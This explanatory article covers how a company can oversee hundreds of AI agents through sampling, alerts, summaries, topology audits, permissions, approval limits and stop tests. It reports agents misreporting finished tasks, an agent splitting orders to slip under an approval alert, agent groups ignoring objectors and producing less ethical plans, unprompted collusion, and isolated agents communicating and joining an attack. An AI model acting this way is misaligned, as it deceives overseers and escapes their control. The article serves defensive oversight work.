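| 1 | 60 | 67% | 2 |
| 10 | 600 | 6.7% | 15 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.07% | 1,500 |

Reading everything the agents do would take more people than there are agents, and reviewers might still miss some faults that lie in how two actions fit together. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. A reviewer who reads a refunds agent's work in the morning and a reports agent's work in the afternoon may not notice that the two use different exchange rates.

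### What sampling, alerts and summaries recover

A random sample shows roughly how common a problem is. In an eight-hour day the reviewer can read 320 of 48,000 actions. If 1% of actions break a rule, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If one action in 10,000 does, or about five a day, the chance is only 3%. Even if all 320 actions follow the rules, the true rate could be as high as 0.9%, or nearly 450 violations a day. Sampling therefore works well for frequent faults, such as badly named files, but poorly for rare ones, such as a payment to the wrong customer.

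Alerts direct the reviewer to suspicious actions. Suppose six of the 6,000 actions each hour are harmful, and a program flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It produces about 65 alerts an hour, of which about five are real. The reviewer can check 40 of them, and so sees just over half of the harmful actions, compared with 0.7% if the 40 were chosen at random from all actions. With a thousand agents, however, there are about 650 alerts an hour, and the reviewer sees only one harmful action in eighteen. The company would need fewer false alarms as well as more reviewers.

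Alerts also catch only what someone thought to define, and they usually check one action at a time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a company requires approval for orders above $10,000. An agent that keeps goods in stock splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. No single purchase triggers an alert, but a rule that adds up each day's orders would catch them.

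Other agents can also summarise the work. If each summary covers 150 actions, the reviewer's 40 summaries cover all 6,000, but the reviewer depends on what the summaries include. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Shapira and colleagues in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could send email and run commands on a computer. In several cases an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

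A separate agent that reads the trace doesn't have to rely on the worker's report, but if it runs the same model, it may overlook the same mistakes. Code can also check each summary against the system's own records, as in the earlier example of the deleted refunds tests. The reviewer can read a few full traces each day to learn how often the summaries leave out something important. This could become harder over time if, as Reid and colleagues warn, agents that mostly message each other develop a shorthand people can't read.

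### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how code review changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which someone normally reviews before it is merged into the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

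The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If these shares cover the same months as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds. People were therefore doing more careful reviewing in total, but they couldn't keep up with the growth. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many without a comment as before.

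Quality did not collapse by the available measures. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and the merge rate fell by six percentage points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. This is evidence against the prediction that a product's quality collapses once people stop reading most of the changes.

The study doesn't show that the lost review was unnecessary. A high merge rate is weaker evidence when automatic approval has replaced some of the reviewers, and counting reversals misses faults that nobody has noticed yet. The researchers say their measures also miss code that will be hard to maintain. The company had an unlimited budget for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may find the change harder. Its developers also directed the tools themselves, whereas an orchestrator could assign work that no person had asked for.

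He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the amount and thoroughness of review, and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. The invoicing company might let agents change the wording of help pages without review but require a person to read every change to the payment processor file.

### Why checking each agent doesn't certify the group

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia argue that agents that are safe individually aren't necessarily safe together. In another invented example, a shop's forecasting agent predicts that demand for old games consoles will rise by 300%. The inventory agent orders a large stock, and the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. Each agent would have passed a test of its own job, because the mistake comes from the combination of their decisions.

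They describe six ways groups of agents fail: errors that spread, misunderstood messages, blind spots shared by copies of one model, pressure to agree, wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do, and conflicting goals. They rate an orchestrated team as highly exposed to the first three, and agents with separate, continuing jobs in different departments as highly exposed to all six. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and cover only systems in which one organisation controls every agent.

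Conflicting goals can cause trouble even when every agent is competent. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, study social dilemmas, in which each participant acts sensibly for whoever it represents but the group does badly. For example, if a hundred agents each rerun every test after every small edit to be careful, the shared test servers may become too slow for any of them to finish.

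*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with single agents running the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, they had to write a business plan where the profitable course could harm people, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits from loans. In the other two, they had to write software. One program recommended news articles in a setting where false ones attracted more views, and the other decided which patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

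Shen and colleagues scored each result for business value and for ethics. A plan's ethics score measured how well it followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups scored higher than single agents on business value and lower on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each plan gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and groups 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but refusals explained only about 22% of the difference.

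The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow subtasks, and agents that handled only the financial projections or the web searches didn't consider the ethics of the whole plan. Objections also failed to spread. Some agents raised concerns by email, but the others ignored these agents and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed an approach that maximised false articles, and the reviewing agent approved it despite having written a more balanced program itself.

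The size of the gap depended on the model.

| Task | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With a newer model, the gap between single agents and groups nearly disappeared on two kinds of task but stayed the same on the third. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent. Groups don't always behave worse than their members, but a good result for a single agent doesn't show how a group will behave. The experiment tested groups of at most 16 agents, so it doesn't show whether the gap would grow in a group of a hundred.

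Other papers support this. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), copies of one model discussed moral dilemmas until they agreed, and the group favoured the best overall outcome more than the model did alone. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites market experiments in which agents divided up customers without being told to collude, and suggests auditing groups as well as individual agents.

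The company can run such an audit on a test version of its product. It could ask one agent, then the full team, to clear a backlog of refunds that would go faster without identity checks. It would then count how often each skips the checks. If the team skips more, the company can repeat the rule requiring them in every worker's instructions and test again. Adding a reviewing agent may not be enough, since Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of review didn't close the gap.

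### The topology on paper and the topology in use

An audit also has to cover the paths that information takes, which may differ from those in the design. An orchestrator with a hundred workers has a hundred planned channels, but the workers could also pass information through shared files, code comments or the task list. A planned channel may also go unused, as happened when agents in the business tasks stopped emailing those that objected. According to CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, in July 2026 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents acted together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

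A program can draw the real topology from the trace by adding an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever B reads something A wrote. It can then compare the arrows with the design. It doesn't need to understand the messages, so it can check all 4,950 pairs of agents. An unexpected arrow between two of the rivals writing the money module would mean their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

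The trace won't show channels that the company doesn't record, such as a public website that two agents can edit. The company can test for these by giving one agent a made-up invoice number and searching the other agents' contexts for it. If the number turns up, there is a channel, but its absence doesn't rule one out, because the agent may have had no reason to use it.

### Imposed and self-chosen structure

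Designers disagree about whether to impose a fixed structure on a large system. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues for doing so. Human organisations don't assume that every employee is reliable, so they separate duties. For instance, the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. The paper proposes enforcing the same separation among agents by controlling what information each can see, so that unreliable agents can form a reliable system.

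This seems to conflict with the results from Shen and colleagues, in which agents with a narrow view forgot the wider rules. The company can avoid some of the conflict by giving every agent the same rules and restricting only their evidence and permissions. A testing agent that can't see the refunds code still needs the rule that no refund may go out without an identity check.

Noam Brown of OpenAI argues against rigid structure. In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he called many earlier multi-agent methods "very heuristic" and said they hadn't followed the bitter lesson. The bitter lesson is computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which improve with more computation eventually beat methods built on human ideas about a task. A hierarchy with a planner, a coder and a reviewer is one such idea, and a better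 model may not need it.

According to Understanding AI, the diagrams OpenAI showed developers in 2025 still had a strict hierarchy, but its newer agents create their own structures to suit the task. Other OpenAI researchers agree with Brown that multi-agent work could become a new way to turn computation into better results. However, the interviews offer little direct evidence about structure. The 10,000-agent run doesn't provide that evidence either, because Brown gives the model most of the credit. He also acknowledges an advantage of structure. Cicero, his earlier system for the negotiation game Diplomacy, based its messages on specific planned actions, and safety researchers liked that people could interpret and steer it.

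*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared four ways of organising eight GPT-4.1 mini agents. Another model scored their answers on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| How agents get their roles | Quality |
|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns them | 0.640 |
| Agents work in a fixed order, and each chooses after reading the earlier work | 0.724 |
| Agents announce their intentions, then all choose | 0.510 |
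| All choose at once, using records of past tasks | 0.503 |

The best design was a pipeline where agents chose their own roles. It also beat the coordinator by 12–14% with three stronger models and sixteen agents. Dochkina attributes this to each agent in the pipeline being able to see finished work, whereas agents that chose simultaneously often duplicated each other's roles. The result supports Brown's view on roles but not on order, since the design that gave agents complete freedom did worst.

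As in other pipelines, the agents take turns, so sixteen agents need sixteen model calls in a row. Weaker models may need more structure. In a separate test, letting agents choose their own roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.5% and lowered GLM-5's by 9.6%. Dochkina is the sole author. A model's opinion of an answer is also weak evidence of whether the agents would follow rules while changing a real product.

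An imposed structure makes a system easier to predict and a failure easier to trace, but the planner can become a bottleneck and the plan may not fit the task. The structure may also give false confidence if nobody checks whether the agents follow it.

When agents choose their own structure, an engineer has to reconstruct who did what before looking for the agent at fault. Permissions are also harder to set. The eight agents in Dochkina's experiment invented 5,006 different roles, too many for a company to write a list of permissions for each. The company can instead attach permissions to tasks, so that an agent working on emails can edit the templates but can't reach the payment processor, whatever its role.

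### Limits that work without reading everything

Permissions work at any scale if code enforces them outside the model, but the company has to consider what agents can do together. If one agent can read customer records and another can email people outside the company, together they can leak the records, although neither could alone. The company could remove one of those permissions or block data from passing between the two agents.

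Refund limits, like token budgets, have to cover the whole group of agents. If the company limits refunds from the shared account to $1,000 an hour, adding agents doesn't raise that total.

The company can let agents take reversible actions freely if it has practised restoring the files and database, but a person should approve the others, such as payments and emails to customers. Suppose 0.5% of actions need approval. The largest number of agents one reviewer can support is

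N = R / (a × s)

where R is the number of approvals the reviewer can handle per hour, a is the number of actions each agent takes per hour, and s is the share that need approval. With R = 40, a = 60 and s = 0.005, N is about 133. The company should stay well below this because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average delay of 1/(40 − 30) hours, or six minutes, with 100 agents. With 130 agents it is an hour. The reviewer may then start approving requests without reading them, as people at the company that He and colleagues studied increasingly seemed to do.

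As a system grows, the company running it has to be able to stop it faster. If each agent takes one action a minute and stopping them all takes five minutes, a hundred agents take 500 more actions and a thousand take 5,000. To keep the number at 500, the company would have to stop a thousand agents in 30 seconds. It should test its stopping procedure during a real run, without warning the agents, and check that any jobs they scheduled for later stop too. If some programs keep running, the company can also stop the agents by cancelling their passwords and access keys.

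The company can also use these tests to decide when to stop adding agents. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm, and comparing the results with a baseline, such as a single agent. The company might go from eight agents to sixteen, then thirty-two, and at each step repeat the refunds audit, compare the topology with the design, measure the wait for approvals, stop the system and restore the data. It should do the same after changing the model, since Reid and colleagues warn that a new version can alter how the whole group behaves. If thirty-two agents finish more work than sixteen but the company can no longer restore the customer records within an hour, it should go back to sixteen until it fixes the problem.
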